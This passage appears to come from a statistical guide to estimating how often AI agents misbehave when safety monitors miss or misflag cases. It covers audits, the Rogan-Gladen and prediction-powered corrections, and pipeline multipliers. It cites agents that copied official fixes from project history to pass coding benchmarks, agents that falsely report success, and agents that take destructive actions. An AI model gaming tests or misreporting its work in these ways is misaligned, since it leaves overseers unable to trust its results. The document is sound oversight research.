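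A second person should read every unflagged transcript that the first reviewer labelled an incident. There will be few of them, so this takes little time. The second reader should also get a random sample of the transcripts that the first reviewer considered harmless, mixed in with the incidents and without the first reviewer's labels. Rechecking the incidents alone could only remove cases, so the estimated miss rate would tend to be too low.

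If reviewers overlook real incidents, the effect on estimated recall depends on which ones they overlook. Suppose they miss a third of the false reports in both the flagged and unflagged groups. A full review would find 100 of the 150 flagged cases and 300 of the 450 unflagged ones. The estimated total would fall from 600 to 400, but estimated recall would still be 25 per cent. More probably, cases that are hard for the monitor are also hard for people, so reviewers miss a larger share of the unflagged cases, which always makes estimated recall too high. If they recognise 95 per cent of the flagged cases but only 60 per cent of the unflagged ones, for example, estimated recall rises to 35 per cent.

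Using a second language model to produce the reference labels is likely to make this worse, since similar models tend to make the same mistakes. A model can still reduce how much people have to read if they check a random sample of its labels, including those that agree with the monitor. The organisers can also add transcripts with known incidents, without telling the reviewers, to measure how many they recognise. Staged incidents tend to be more obvious than real ones, so a reviewer who misses a third of them will probably miss at least a third of the real ones.

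Other disagreements come from a vague definition of the category rather than mistakes. An analyst can then calculate recall twice, once counting the doubtful cases as incidents and once leaving them out. If the two results are 25 per cent and 45 per cent, a bigger sample won't resolve the difference, and the developer has to decide what the category should include.

### Incidents outside every category

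A monitor's recall is unknown, and usually low, for kinds of incident that nobody has thought of. On SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair known software faults, some agents looked through the project's saved history and copied the official repair. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (*Hodoscope*, 2026) showed one of these actions to Claude Opus 4.6. The model called the search "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the loophole.

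The simplest precaution is to give reviewers an "other" box and ask them to describe anything that seems wrong. Because the sample is random, its weights also apply to these cases. Three unexpected incidents in a random 1,000 of 99,850 transcripts suggest about 300 in all, with a wide uncertainty interval. But a sample of this size will seldom include a new behaviour that occurs in 1 session in 10,000.

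Hodoscope, a tool by Zhong and colleagues, compares groups of agents to find behaviour that is more common in one group than in the others. It splits each session into single actions, has a language model summarise each action without project-specific details, and places similar summaries close together on a map. A person then reviews the areas where one group's actions are unusually dense and decides whether anything is wrong.

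Zhong and colleagues used this method to discover a loophole in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. The test's designers had left the original code in the project's history. After the maintainers closed the loophole, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50 to 18.8 per cent, and four other models lost about 12 points each. Zhong and colleagues also calculated how many actions a reviewer would have to inspect to reach the first confirmed case. For Commit0, the average was 1 with the tool and 6 with random sampling. The averages were 3 and 29 for the SWE-bench loophole, and 4 and 91 for a set of impossible coding tasks.

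The tool relies on differences between groups, so if every model exaggerates its success about equally often, the comparison won't reveal it. The tool also picks the most distinctive actions instead of a random sample, so a reviewer can't use the number of bad actions found to estimate how often they occur.

Users' reactions are another source of leads. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models at OpenAI can detect and diagnose unknown misbehaviour from users' responses. This should work well for failures that annoy users immediately, but it will work badly when users believe a false report of success or are happy with the misbehaviour.

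Once either method has turned up a new behaviour, developers can define it as a category and add a description of it to the monitor's instructions. Zhong and colleagues found that such descriptions helped weaker judges recognise newly discovered behaviour. The new category's count will then rise suddenly from zero, because the monitor was not checking for it before. To find out whether the behaviour itself is new, developers who have kept their old transcripts can run the updated monitor on them and audit a sample from the earlier months.

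## Correcting a rate for misses and false alarms

Once an audit has measured a monitor's recall and specificity, researchers can use simple algebra to estimate the share of records that contain an incident from the share the monitor flags. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and researchers now apply it to language models that grade other models. It works well for common incidents, but for rare ones a tiny error in the specificity can reduce the estimate to zero or make it negative.

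### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Flags come from incidents that the monitor catches and from clean records that it flags by mistake. The flagged rate, meaning the share of all records with a flag, is therefore

flagged rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

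The numerator is the flagged rate minus the false alarm rate. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is recall minus the false alarm rate. It measures how much more likely the monitor is to flag an incident than a clean record. If J is zero, the monitor flags incidents and clean records at the same rate, so its flags contain no information about prevalence.

In the running example, 600 of 100,000 transcripts contain a false report of success, and the monitor's recall for them is 0.25. Suppose its specificity is 0.999, so it wrongly flags 1 clean transcript in 1,000. It then flags 150 false reports and about 99 of the other 99,400 transcripts, or 0.249 per cent of the total. The formula recovers the true rate:

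(0.00249 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.25 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00149 / 0.249 = 0.6 per cent

The uncorrected flagged rate can be too low or too high, because misses lower it and false alarms raise it. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive the prevalence at which the two cancel. For this monitor, it is 0.13 per cent, or 133 false reports. The monitor would miss 100 of those and raise 100 false alarms. At any lower prevalence, the flagged rate is too high. False alarms also make changes in the true rate look smaller. If false reports halved from 600 to 300, flags would drop by only 30 per cent, from 249 to 175.

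*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards et al., 2026) explains that analysts can use the same correction to compare groups, by correcting the rate in each group and then comparing the corrected rates.

### Why specificity matters most for rare incidents

The table shows what happens if an analyst sees the same 249 flags and uses the correct recall, but is slightly wrong about specificity.

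| Assumed specificity | False alarms subtracted | Estimated false reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 998 |
| 0.9995 | 50 | 799 |
| 0.999 (correct) | 100 | 600 |
| 0.998 | 200 | 199 |
| 0.9975 | 250 | −2 |

An error of 0.05 in recall changes the estimate less than an error of 0.001 in specificity, because recall applies to 600 transcripts and specificity to the other 99,400. With the correct specificity, a recall of 0.20 gives an estimate of 751 and a recall of 0.30 gives 500.

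Measuring specificity precisely enough takes a huge number of labels. If reviewers label 1,000 clean transcripts and find that the monitor flagged one of them, the 95 per cent interval for the false alarm rate runs from almost zero to 0.56 per cent, which is wider than the range in the table. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would require about 100,000 clean transcripts.

The flagged rate provides a check on the estimated false alarm rate, because a monitor that flags 0.249 per cent of records can't have a false alarm rate much above 0.25 per cent on those records. A corrected rate below zero usually means that the specificity was measured on data unlike the current traffic, or that it was too imprecise to use. Analysts should not round such a rate up to zero and report that there were no incidents.

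Lee and colleagues use a variance formula that shows where the uncertainty comes from. If n is the number of records the monitor has read, and people have labelled m₁ incidents and m₀ clean records to measure its error rates, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately (A + B + C) / J², where

A = flagged rate × (1 − flagged rate) / n

B = (1 − prevalence)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀

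C = prevalence² × recall × (1 − recall) / m₁

Suppose a developer has labels for 1,000 false reports and 1,000 clean transcripts. An estimate of 600 false reports then has a standard error of about 405, and 97 per cent of the variance comes from B, the uncertainty about specificity. Even the best split of the 2,000 labels, about 12 clean transcripts for each false report, would only lower the standard error to about 310.

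Having people review every flag takes much less work, about 42 hours for 249 flags at ten minutes each. Reviewers discard the 99 false alarms and confirm the other 150, and the formula reduces to the confirmed count divided by recall, which gives 150 / 0.25 = 600. If the developer measured recall on 1,000 false reports, the standard error falls to about 60.

Reviewers' mistakes still affect the estimate, though less. If they wrongly confirm 5 of the 99 false alarms, the estimate rises to 620. If they wrongly dismiss 15 of the 150 real cases, it falls to 540. That drop doesn't occur if the developer also measured recall after review, counting an incident as caught only if reviewers confirmed it.

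When there are too many flags to review, people can check a random sample of them and use the precision:

prevalence = flagged rate × precision / recall

OpenAI's deception monitor has a flagged rate of 2.1 per cent, a precision of 81 per cent and a recall of 84 per cent. The formula gives a corrected rate of 2.0 per cent, because the false alarms and misses almost cancel. But the precision was measured on an internal test set, and the formula requires the precision of flags from ordinary use.

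### The Santa Clara dispute

A mistake about specificity led to a public argument early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Few people with mild symptoms had been able to get a test, so nobody knew how many had caught the virus. *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues, 2020) reported that 50 of the 3,330 county residents tested in April 2020, or 1.5 per cent, tested positive for antibodies, a sign of past infection.

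The sample had too many white women and too few Hispanic and Asian residents, so the team gave more weight to under-represented groups, which raised the rate to 2.8 per cent. It then corrected for the test's errors under three sets of assumptions, which gave estimates of 2.5 to 4.2 per cent, or 48,000 to 81,000 infections. That was 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. These estimates implied that the virus killed 0.12 to 0.2 per cent of the people it infected, compared with estimates of 0.5 to 1 per cent from places with large outbreaks.

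The specificity figure came from blood samples taken before the pandemic. The manufacturer had tested 371 and got 2 false positives, and the Stanford team tested another 30, all negative. Two errors in 401 samples is a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent, so about 17 of the 50 positives among the 3,330 people tested would be false. But two errors are too few to estimate a rate reliably. The team's 95 per cent interval for specificity ran from 98.3 to 99.9 per cent. At 98.3 per cent, the test would produce about 57 false positives, more than the 50 positives found. The highest estimate, 4.2 per cent, came from assuming no false positives, based on the 30 Stanford samples.

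Bendavid and colleagues had warned that their estimate would drop below 1 per cent if specificity was less than 97.9 per cent. That threshold was too reassuring because they calculated it from the weighted rate of 2.8 per cent. With the raw rate of 1.5 per cent, a specificity of 98.5 per cent is enough to bring the estimate to zero, and that value was within the team's interval for specificity.

Salon's *Scientists feud over hyped Stanford coronavirus antibody study* (2020) quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman, who wrote that the Stanford researchers "owe us all an apology". According to a note to Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair*, critics said that the study could not rule out that every positive was false. They also objected that the team had recruited volunteers through Facebook, which may have attracted people who suspected they had been infected. Correcting for the test's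 errors would not remove that bias.

Two weeks later the team released a revised version with far more control data. Thirteen sets of uninfected samples, 3,324 in all, produced 16 false positives, again about 0.5 per cent. If the error rates were the same everywhere, these data would settle much of the argument. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (Gelman, 2020) pooled the data and obtained a 95 per cent interval of 0.7 to 1.9 per cent for the infection rate.

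But the false positives were unevenly spread across the 13 sets. Seven sets, with 2,412 samples, had none. The other six had all 16 among only 912 samples, a rate of 1.8 per cent. Nobody knew which group the county's tests resembled, and a rate of 1.8 per cent would be enough to explain every positive in Santa Clara.

### Bayesian correction

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the survey with a Bayesian method that accounts for this uncertainty. The method weights every combination of prevalence, recall and specificity by how well it explains the data. For the first version of the study, the data were the 50 positives among 3,330 residents, 399 negatives among 401 uninfected samples, and 103 positives among 122 infected ones. The analyst then finds the range of prevalences that holds 95 per cent of the total weight.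 Since the analysis only includes prevalences between 0 and 100 per cent, the estimate can't be negative.

This gave an interval of 0 to 1.8 per cent. For the revised version, Gelman and Carpenter used a hierarchical model, which allows error rates to differ between laboratories and estimates from the data how much they do. With very weak assumptions about the size of those differences, the interval widened to 0 to 16 per cent. The upper end was far above the 1.5 per cent of people who tested positive because there were just three studies of the test's recall, too few to rule out that the test missed more than nine infections in ten. When they assumed, more realistically, that recall and specificity varied only moderately, the interval was 0.1 to 2.1 per cent.

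These intervals aren't directly comparable with the original 2.5 to 4.2 per cent, because Gelman and Carpenter lacked the individual records needed to reweight the sample. They concluded that the data fitted both the original claim and an infection rate near zero. This casts doubt on the study's certainty but doesn't show that few people had been infected. The journal version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), kept the weighted estimate of 2.8 per cent but gave an interval of 1.3 to 4.2 per cent. Its unweighted estimate was 1.2 per cent.

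Developers can make the same mistake if they measure a monitor's specificity on one team's transcripts and use it for everyone's. If developers have control data from several teams or products, a hierarchical model helps because it estimates how much specificity might differ in a new one. Gelman and Carpenter also suggest retesting the positives, the medical equivalent of reviewing a monitor's flags. Reviewing flags is usually better because it removes most of the uncertainty instead of just measuring it.

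### When the monitor confuses categories

A monitor that sorts its flags into categories can detect an incident but give it the wrong label. Suppose it labels 5 per cent of destructive actions as false reports, and 10 per cent of false reports as destructive actions, perhaps because their closing messages mention deleted files. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each transcript contains at most one incident and that there are no false alarms.

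| | 200 destructive actions | 600 false reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled destructive action | 180 (90%) | 60 (10%) | 240 |
| Labelled false report | 10 (5%) | 150 (25%) | 160 |
| Unflagged | 10 (5%) | 390 (65%) | 400 |

Dividing each label's count by the monitor's recall for that category gives 267 destructive actions and 640 false reports. Both figures are too high because each count includes some incidents from the other category.

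The percentages form what statisticians call a confusion matrix. With D for the true number of destructive actions and F for false reports, its top two rows give a pair of equations:

0.90 × D + 0.10 × F = 240

0.05 × D + 0.25 × F = 160

Solving them, which amounts to inverting the matrix, gives

D = (0.25 × 240 − 0.10 × 160) / 0.22 = 200

F = (0.90 × 160 − 0.05 × 240) / 0.22 = 600

The 0.22 is the matrix's determinant, 0.90 × 0.25 − 0.10 × 0.05. To allow for false alarms, the analyst adds a column for clean transcripts. With only one incident category, the matrix has one column for incidents and one for clean transcripts. Its determinant is J, and inverting the matrix gives the Rogan-Gladen formula again.

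Inversion becomes unstable when the monitor responds to two categories in almost the same way. Suppose a different monitor labels 45 per cent of the incidents in each category correctly and 35 per cent as the other category. On average, it labels 300 transcripts as destructive actions and 340 as false reports, and the equations give the correct totals of 200 and 600. But if chance moves 15 flags from the second label to the first, the estimates change to 350 and 450. With the original monitor, the same shift would change them to 224 and 535.

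The second monitor's total is still 800, so it detects incidents well enough and its only fault is mixing up the two categories. In this case, an analyst should merge the categories and report one figure. As with the simpler formula, an estimate below zero is a warning sign.

Small calibration sets also make the correction unstable, because errors in the percentages have the same effect as chance differences in the flags. The number of percentages grows quickly with the number of categories, and a monitor with ten categories needs 110 once clean records are included. Lee and colleagues suggest that a correction with many categories may need extra constraints, such as ruling out certain confusions in advance. Where people review every flag, they can move each one to the right category, so the analyst only has to correct for misses.

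### Error rates from other data

All these corrections assume that the monitor makes errors at the same rates in current traffic as in the calibration data, the labelled records used to measure those rates. The prevalence of incidents can differ between the two. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimate stays correct even if incidents are much rarer in real use than in the calibration set, provided that recall and specificity are the same. A developer can therefore measure recall on a set made up entirely of incidents and apply it to traffic where they are 0.6 per cent of records, but can't do the same with precision, which depends on prevalence.

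Recall can change when the mix of incidents within a category changes. Suppose half of the false reports are outright false statements, of which the monitor catches 40 per cent, and half are misleading omissions, of which it catches 10 per cent. Overall recall is 25 per cent. The next quarter again has 600 false reports, but now 150 are false statements and 450 are omissions. The monitor catches 60 and 45 of them, or 105 in total. Dividing by the old recall of 0.25 gives 420, so the developer reports a 30 per cent fall in false reports even though the number has not changed.

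Specificity can change for similar reasons. If agents take on longer tasks with more failed commands, clean transcripts may look more suspicious. A drop in specificity from 0.999 to 0.9985 would produce 50 more false alarms. If nobody reviewed the flags, these would add about 200 non-existent incidents to the estimate.

Lee and colleagues suggest dealing with such changes by measuring error rates separately for different groups of records, such as short and long responses, then correcting each group's rate and combining the results. This works for session length, because the developer knows the length of every session. It doesn't work directly for statements and omissions, because nobody knows how many of the missed incidents were statements and how many were omissions. Measuring that requires fresh labels from current traffic.

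### Prediction-powered inference

Anyone who has fresh labels from a random sample of current traffic can skip recall and specificity altogether. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the monitor's flagged rate over all records and adds the monitor's average error in the labelled sample:

prevalence = flagged rate + average of (label − verdict)

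Labels and verdicts are 1 for an incident and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the verdict from the label therefore gives +1 for a miss, −1 for a false alarm and 0 for a correct verdict.

Suppose reviewers label a random 2,000 of the 100,000 transcripts. On average, they will find nine false reports that the monitor missed and two false alarms. The average error is (9 − 2) / 2,000, or 0.35 per cent. Adding this to the flagged rate of 0.249 per cent gives 0.6 per cent.

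The method doesn't divide by J, so a weak monitor doesn't make the estimate unstable. The analyst also doesn't need to know why the monitor makes mistakes or whether its recall has changed since last quarter, because the sample measures the monitor's net error in current traffic. The sample has to be drawn at random from the period the analyst wants to measure.

An old sample can be badly misleading. Suppose false reports double to 1,200 and the monitor's error rates stay the same. The flagged rate rises to 0.399 per cent. Adding last quarter's correction of 0.35 percentage points gives 0.75 per cent, far below the true 1.2 per cent, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the right answer. When the share of omissions rises, as in the earlier example, the formula gives the wrong answer because it relies on the old recall, and a fresh random sample is the method that works.

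A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the monitor:

prevalence = share of incidents in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in all records − flagged rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, while setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The best value depends on how well the monitor's verdicts predict the human labels, and is about 0.6 for the false reports.

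For rare incidents, the monitor may help little. If the labelled sample is small relative to the total traffic, PPI++ reduces the variance by a fraction roughly equal to precision times recall, compared with using the labels alone. For false reports, that is 0.60 × 0.25, or 15 per cent, so the monitor saves the developer about 15 labels in 100. For destructive actions with the same false alarm rate, it is 0.64 × 0.90, or 58 per cent. This saving is large in theory, but 2,000 random transcripts would contain only about four destructive actions, which is too few for the usual confidence interval formulas to work.

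### Tests on language-model judges

Most recent work on these corrections concerns language models that judge whether another model's answer is correct, or which of two answers is better. The same math applies to these judges as to safety monitors, with correct answers or wins in place of incidents. Correct answers and wins are usually much more common than safety incidents, which makes the correction easier.

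Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan-Gladen correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers for six older models, and the researchers used a tenth of the human votes to measure its error rates. The correction removed nearly all the bias in the models' win rates. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99 per cent of trials and were, on average, 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

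Chen, Lu and colleagues found the same method nearly useless on other data from Chatbot Arena in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). They compared Claude Opus 4 with three rival models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and used a tenth of the votes as labels. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide on average, so they ruled out almost nothing. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true value about as often as they should.

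The two results probably differ because one set of judges had a harder task. Lee and colleagues' models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so their answers were often easy to tell apart. Chen and colleagues' models were closely matched, and their judges had J values between 0.14 and 0.46. Dividing by a J of 0.14 multiplies any error by about seven. Chen and colleagues also had fewer than 50 labels per pair.

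They also proved that, when the labels are a random sample of the same data, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. This is because the Rogan-Gladen formula uses the sample only to measure the judge's error rates, not to count incidents, which wastes a lot of information when incidents are rare. Lee and colleagues' results imply that, with 90 per cent recall and specificity, their correction beats counting the incidents in a random sample of the same size only when prevalence is between 17 and 83 per cent.

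An advantage of the Rogan-Gladen approach is that developers can in principle measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this reuse on two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers and used them to correct both models' scores.

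In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with Qwen's rates widened that gap to 33 points (95 per cent interval 19 to 49). The judge had marked 99 per cent of Qwen's correct answers as correct but only 75 per cent of Gemma's, so the correction treated many of Gemma's correct answers as wrong and estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24 per cent when it was 77.

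Fiedler recommends calculating J separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear reason not to share. In mathematics, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the difference was not statistically significant. The two models were equally good at mathematics to within 0.3 points, but correcting both with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A large difference in J is therefore a good reason not to share error rates, but sharing can still be misleading when the difference is small.

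PPI++ used separate labels for each model and correctly put Gemma ahead in biology. But it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that did not include the true lead of 4.8 points. With such a weak judge, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, and Gemma's lead was probably larger in the third of the questions that Fiedler had set aside for labelling.

Fiedler's formula for the error from sharing shows which mismatch matters most. If the borrowed recall and specificity differ slightly from the right ones, the error is approximately

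(prevalence × difference in recall − (1 − prevalence) × difference in specificity) / J

where each difference is the right value minus the borrowed one. Fiedler's models answered most of these questions correctly, so differences in recall mattered more. At a prevalence of 0.6 per cent, a difference in specificity counts 166 times as much as an equal difference in recall. A developer who borrows error rates from an older model should therefore at least review the new model's flags, which leaves only recall to borrow.

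### Matching the method to the data

The table compares the methods on the 600 false reports. The standard errors come from the usual large-sample formulas, which are rough here because a random sample of 2,000 transcripts contains only about 12 false reports.

| Labels available | Method | Standard error, in false reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random transcripts | Count the false reports and ignore the monitor | 173 |
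| 2,000 random transcripts | Prediction-powered inference | 166 |
| 2,000 random transcripts | PPI++ | 160 |
| 2,000 random transcripts | Rogan-Gladen | about 420 |
| 1,000 staged false reports, plus review of all 249 flags | Rogan-Gladen | about 60 |

The last figure is by far the smallest, but it relies on the monitor catching staged false reports as often as real ones. If its recall is 50 per cent on staged cases and 25 per cent on real ones, the estimate will be 300 when the true number is 600.

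PPI++ suits a developer who can label a random sample of current traffic, especially when the incidents are fairly common or the monitor is good. It is also the safer choice for comparing two models, as long as each has its own sample. For a rare category that the monitor mostly misses, no formula can make up for a shortage of incidents in the sample. With any of these methods, the analyst has to weight the labels if reviewers sampled some sessions more heavily than others.

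The Rogan-Gladen estimator suits cases where the labels come from another period or a purpose-built test set, with different prevalence but probably the same recall. For rare incidents, it should start from confirmed incidents rather than raw flags. Where nobody can review the flags, perhaps for privacy reasons, a Bayesian analysis still gives an interval that reflects the uncertainty, though it may include zero.

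Developers with labels from both staged cases and a random sample of real traffic can check one estimate against the other. If the staged cases lead to an estimate of 300 and the random sample gives 600 with a standard error of 160, the staged cases were probably too easy, though chance could still explain the gap. A second random sample would help to show which explanation is right, and until then the developer should use the estimate from real traffic.

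## Correcting for losses at each stage of a reporting pipeline

The formulas so far use a single recall figure, as if a monitor caught or missed each incident in one step. Most published counts come from a chain of steps, each of which loses some incidents. Epidemiologists correct such counts by estimating the losses one step at a time. This method requires a believable estimate for every step, but not a complete list of cases.

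### The surveillance pyramid

Most people with food poisoning stay at home until they recover. An illness enters the official statistics only if the patient sees a doctor, the doctor sends a sample to a laboratory, the laboratory runs the right test, the test detects the organism, and someone reports the result. Epidemiologists draw this as a pyramid, with all illnesses at the base and the few reported cases at the tip.

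The probability that an illness reaches the tip is the product of the probabilities at each step, and the multiplier is one divided by that product:

multiplier = 1 / (seeks care × gives sample × right test × test detects × reported)

*Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2011) used this method for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In surveys, 35 per cent of people with bloody diarrhoea had seen a doctor, and 36 per cent of those had given a stool sample. For diarrhoea without blood, the figures were 18 and 19 per cent. About 1 in 8 of the severe (bloody) cases therefore reached a laboratory, compared with 1 in 29 of the mild ones.

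When confirmed cases differ in how likely they were to be counted, each needs its own multiplier. Suppose a laboratory confirms 100 infections, half of them severe, and its tests never fail. The 50 severe cases represent about 397 illnesses and the 50 mild ones 1,462, for a total of 1,859 and an overall multiplier of 18.6. An analyst who first averaged the severe and mild cases' probabilities of being counted would get a multiplier of only 12.5.

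The laboratory steps also vary by organism. Scallan and colleagues found that 25 to 100 per cent of laboratories routinely tested for a given organism, and that the tests detected 28 to 100 per cent of infections. The reporting step caused little loss. In FoodNet, a surveillance network that covers about 15 per cent of the US population, staff collect all the laboratory results themselves, so the multiplier for that step was 1. Where health departments wait for laboratories to report, the multiplier was 1.1 for bacteria and 1.3 for parasites.

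### Confirmed cases and estimated cases

*Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues, 2025) updated the estimates for seven leading organisms. The table compares the earlier and updated estimates for six kinds of bacteria. Most are lower than the confirmed count times the multiplier because they include only illnesses from food eaten in the United States.

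| Bacteria | Confirmed, 2011 | Multiplier, 2011 | Estimate, 2011 | Confirmed, 2025 | Multiplier, 2025 | Estimate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Campylobacter* | 43,696 | 30 | 845,000 | 72,218 | 53 | 1,870,000 |
| *Salmonella* (excluding typhoid) | 41,930 | 29 | 1,030,000 | 55,982 | about 39 | 1,280,000 |
| Toxin-producing *E. coli*, type O157 | 3,704 | 26 | 63,000 | 5,069 | 39 | 86,000 |
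| Toxin-producing *E. coli*, other types | 1,579 | 107 | 113,000 | 15,648 | 43 | 271,000 |
| *Clostridium perfringens* | 1,295 | 747 | 966,000 | 811 | 1,101 | 889,000 |
| *Listeria* | 808 | 2.1 | 1,600 | 779 | 1.7 | 1,250 |

In the 2025 figures, *C. perfringens* and *Listeria* have almost the same number of confirmed cases, but the estimate for *C. perfringens* is about 700 times as high. *Listeria* infections that reach the blood or brain are so serious that the CDC assumed 90 per cent of patients see a doctor and all of those patients give a sample. Given those assumptions, the *Listeria* multiplier of 1.7 implies that the test detects roughly two thirds of infections.

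For *C. perfringens*, the CDC has only the cases that investigators record in outbreaks. Among better-monitored organisms, about 1 confirmed case in 29 belonged to a recorded outbreak, so the CDC multiplied the count by 28.9. It then multiplied by 38.1 for undiagnosed cases, a figure borrowed from *Salmonella*. This second number may be too low. In the 2011 data, hospitals admitted 27 per cent of confirmed *Salmonella* patients but only 0.6 per cent of those with *C. perfringens*, which suggests a milder illness that fewer people take to a doctor. (Outbreak investigators also look for mild cases, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable.)

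Correcting the 2011 figures for missed cases reverses two rankings. In one, type O157 had 2.3 times as many confirmed cases as the other toxin-producing *E. coli*, but the surveillance system was 4.1 times as likely to detect a case of O157, so the other types were more common.

*Campylobacter* had 34 times as many confirmed cases as *C. perfringens* but a lower final estimate of illnesses. The multipliers for missed cases narrow the gap but leave *Campylobacter* ahead, with 1.32 million illnesses to 0.97 million. It falls behind only after Scallan and colleagues remove infections caught abroad or from sources other than food. Readers should therefore check that two corrected counts cover the same kind of event before comparing them.

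A single multiplier per organism also hides how much under-reporting varies with severity. In the 2025 study, the multiplier for *Campylobacter* infections was 53 overall but only 1.7 for hospitalized patients. In Australia, *Estimating Community Incidence of Salmonella, Campylobacter, and Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infections* found that about 1 in 2 severe cases was reported, compared with 1 in 150 mild ones. If an organism starts causing milder illness, its old multiplier will be too low.

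### When the pipeline changes

Between the two American studies, most laboratories switched from growing bacteria in a dish to rapid tests that mostly look for genetic material. The older methods had been especially poor at finding toxin-producing *E. coli* other than O157. Confirmed cases of these other types rose tenfold, but the multiplier fell from 107 to 43. The estimated total, which includes illnesses caught abroad or from sources other than food, therefore rose only about fourfold, to 670,000. Applying the old multiplier to the new count would have given 1.7 million.

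Even the fourfold rise may be partly due to a change in method. The CDC had previously estimated who sees a doctor from whether the patient had bloody diarrhoea, but in 2025 it also used age, sex, race, ethnicity and fever. The multipliers for *Campylobacter*, *Salmonella* and O157 all went up, although the tests had improved. Confirmed *Campylobacter* cases rose by 65 per cent, but the estimated total nearly tripled once the CDC applied the new multiplier. Nobody can tell from these two estimates how much *Campylobacter* infection actually rose. Scallan and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2011 about comparing their estimates with those from 1999.

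Similar estimates can also be misleading. Both studies put foodborne norovirus at about 5.5 million illnesses a year, but only because two changes happened to cancel out. The implied number of norovirus illnesses from all sources rose from about 21 million to 29 million, while the assumed share from food fell from 26 to 19 per cent.

Multipliers also differ between countries. For *Campylobacter*, the Australian study estimated about 10 illnesses per reported case, close to the 9.3 that Tam and colleagues found in the UK and far below the American 53. *Food safety challenges and One Health within Europe* gives 47 for the European Union, based on infections in Swedish travellers, and 40,000 for Bulgaria, though with large uncertainties. Differences in health care and laboratory practice explain some of this variation, and different research methods probably explain some of the rest. Similarly,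 an AI developer should be reluctant to use another company's multiplier.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

The CDC described most of its uncertain inputs with a PERT distribution, a curve defined by a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. In its usual form, its average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

A computer drew a value for each input, calculated the number of illnesses, and repeated this 100,000 times for the 2011 study and 10,000 times for the 2025 one. The CDC reported the average result and a 90 per cent interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5 per cent of results. It also allowed for differences between places and years, which made the intervals wider.

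The resulting intervals are often lopsided. The 2025 estimate for *Campylobacter* is 1.87 million, with an interval of 0.7 to 3.8 million. Dividing by an uncertain probability tends to cause this. If a probability could be between 0.1 and 0.3, its multiplier is 5 at the midpoint but ranges from 3.3 to 10.

The interval for *C. perfringens* runs from 19,300 to 3.1 million. Its lower end is 13 times the upper end of the *Listeria* interval, so *C. perfringens* is clearly more common than *Listeria*. But the *Salmonella* interval, 0.9 to 1.8 million, lies entirely inside the *C. perfringens* interval, so we can't tell from these data which of those two is more common.

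These intervals include only the uncertainty that the CDC put into the model. Scallan Walter and colleagues relied on judgement for about a tenth of the inputs, and other experts might have chosen different values. They also drew the multipliers for different organisms independently, although several depend on the same survey of who sees a doctor. If that survey overstated care-seeking, the estimates for *Campylobacter*, *Salmonella* and *E. coli* would all be too low. The interval for all illnesses, 5.9 to 15.4 million, is therefore probably too narrow.

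### The same calculation for transcripts

Suppose a developer's agents again produce 200 destructive actions and 600 false reports of success, but its monitoring now has several stages and covers 85 per cent of sessions. A lightweight filter selects suspicious transcripts, a larger model reviews them, and people confirm or dismiss what the model passes on. The table shows the share of incidents that get through each stage and the average number left.

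| Stage | Destructive actions: share surviving | Number left | False reports: share surviving | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | – | 200 | – | 600 |
| Coverage | 0.85 | 170 | 0.85 | 510 |
| First filter | 0.8 | 136 | 0.3 | 153 |
| Model reviewer | 0.7 | 95 | 0.5 | 77 |
| Human confirmation | 0.9 | 86 | 0.9 | 69 |

The multipliers are

destructive actions: 1 / (0.85 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 2.3

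false reports: 1 / (0.85 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 8.7

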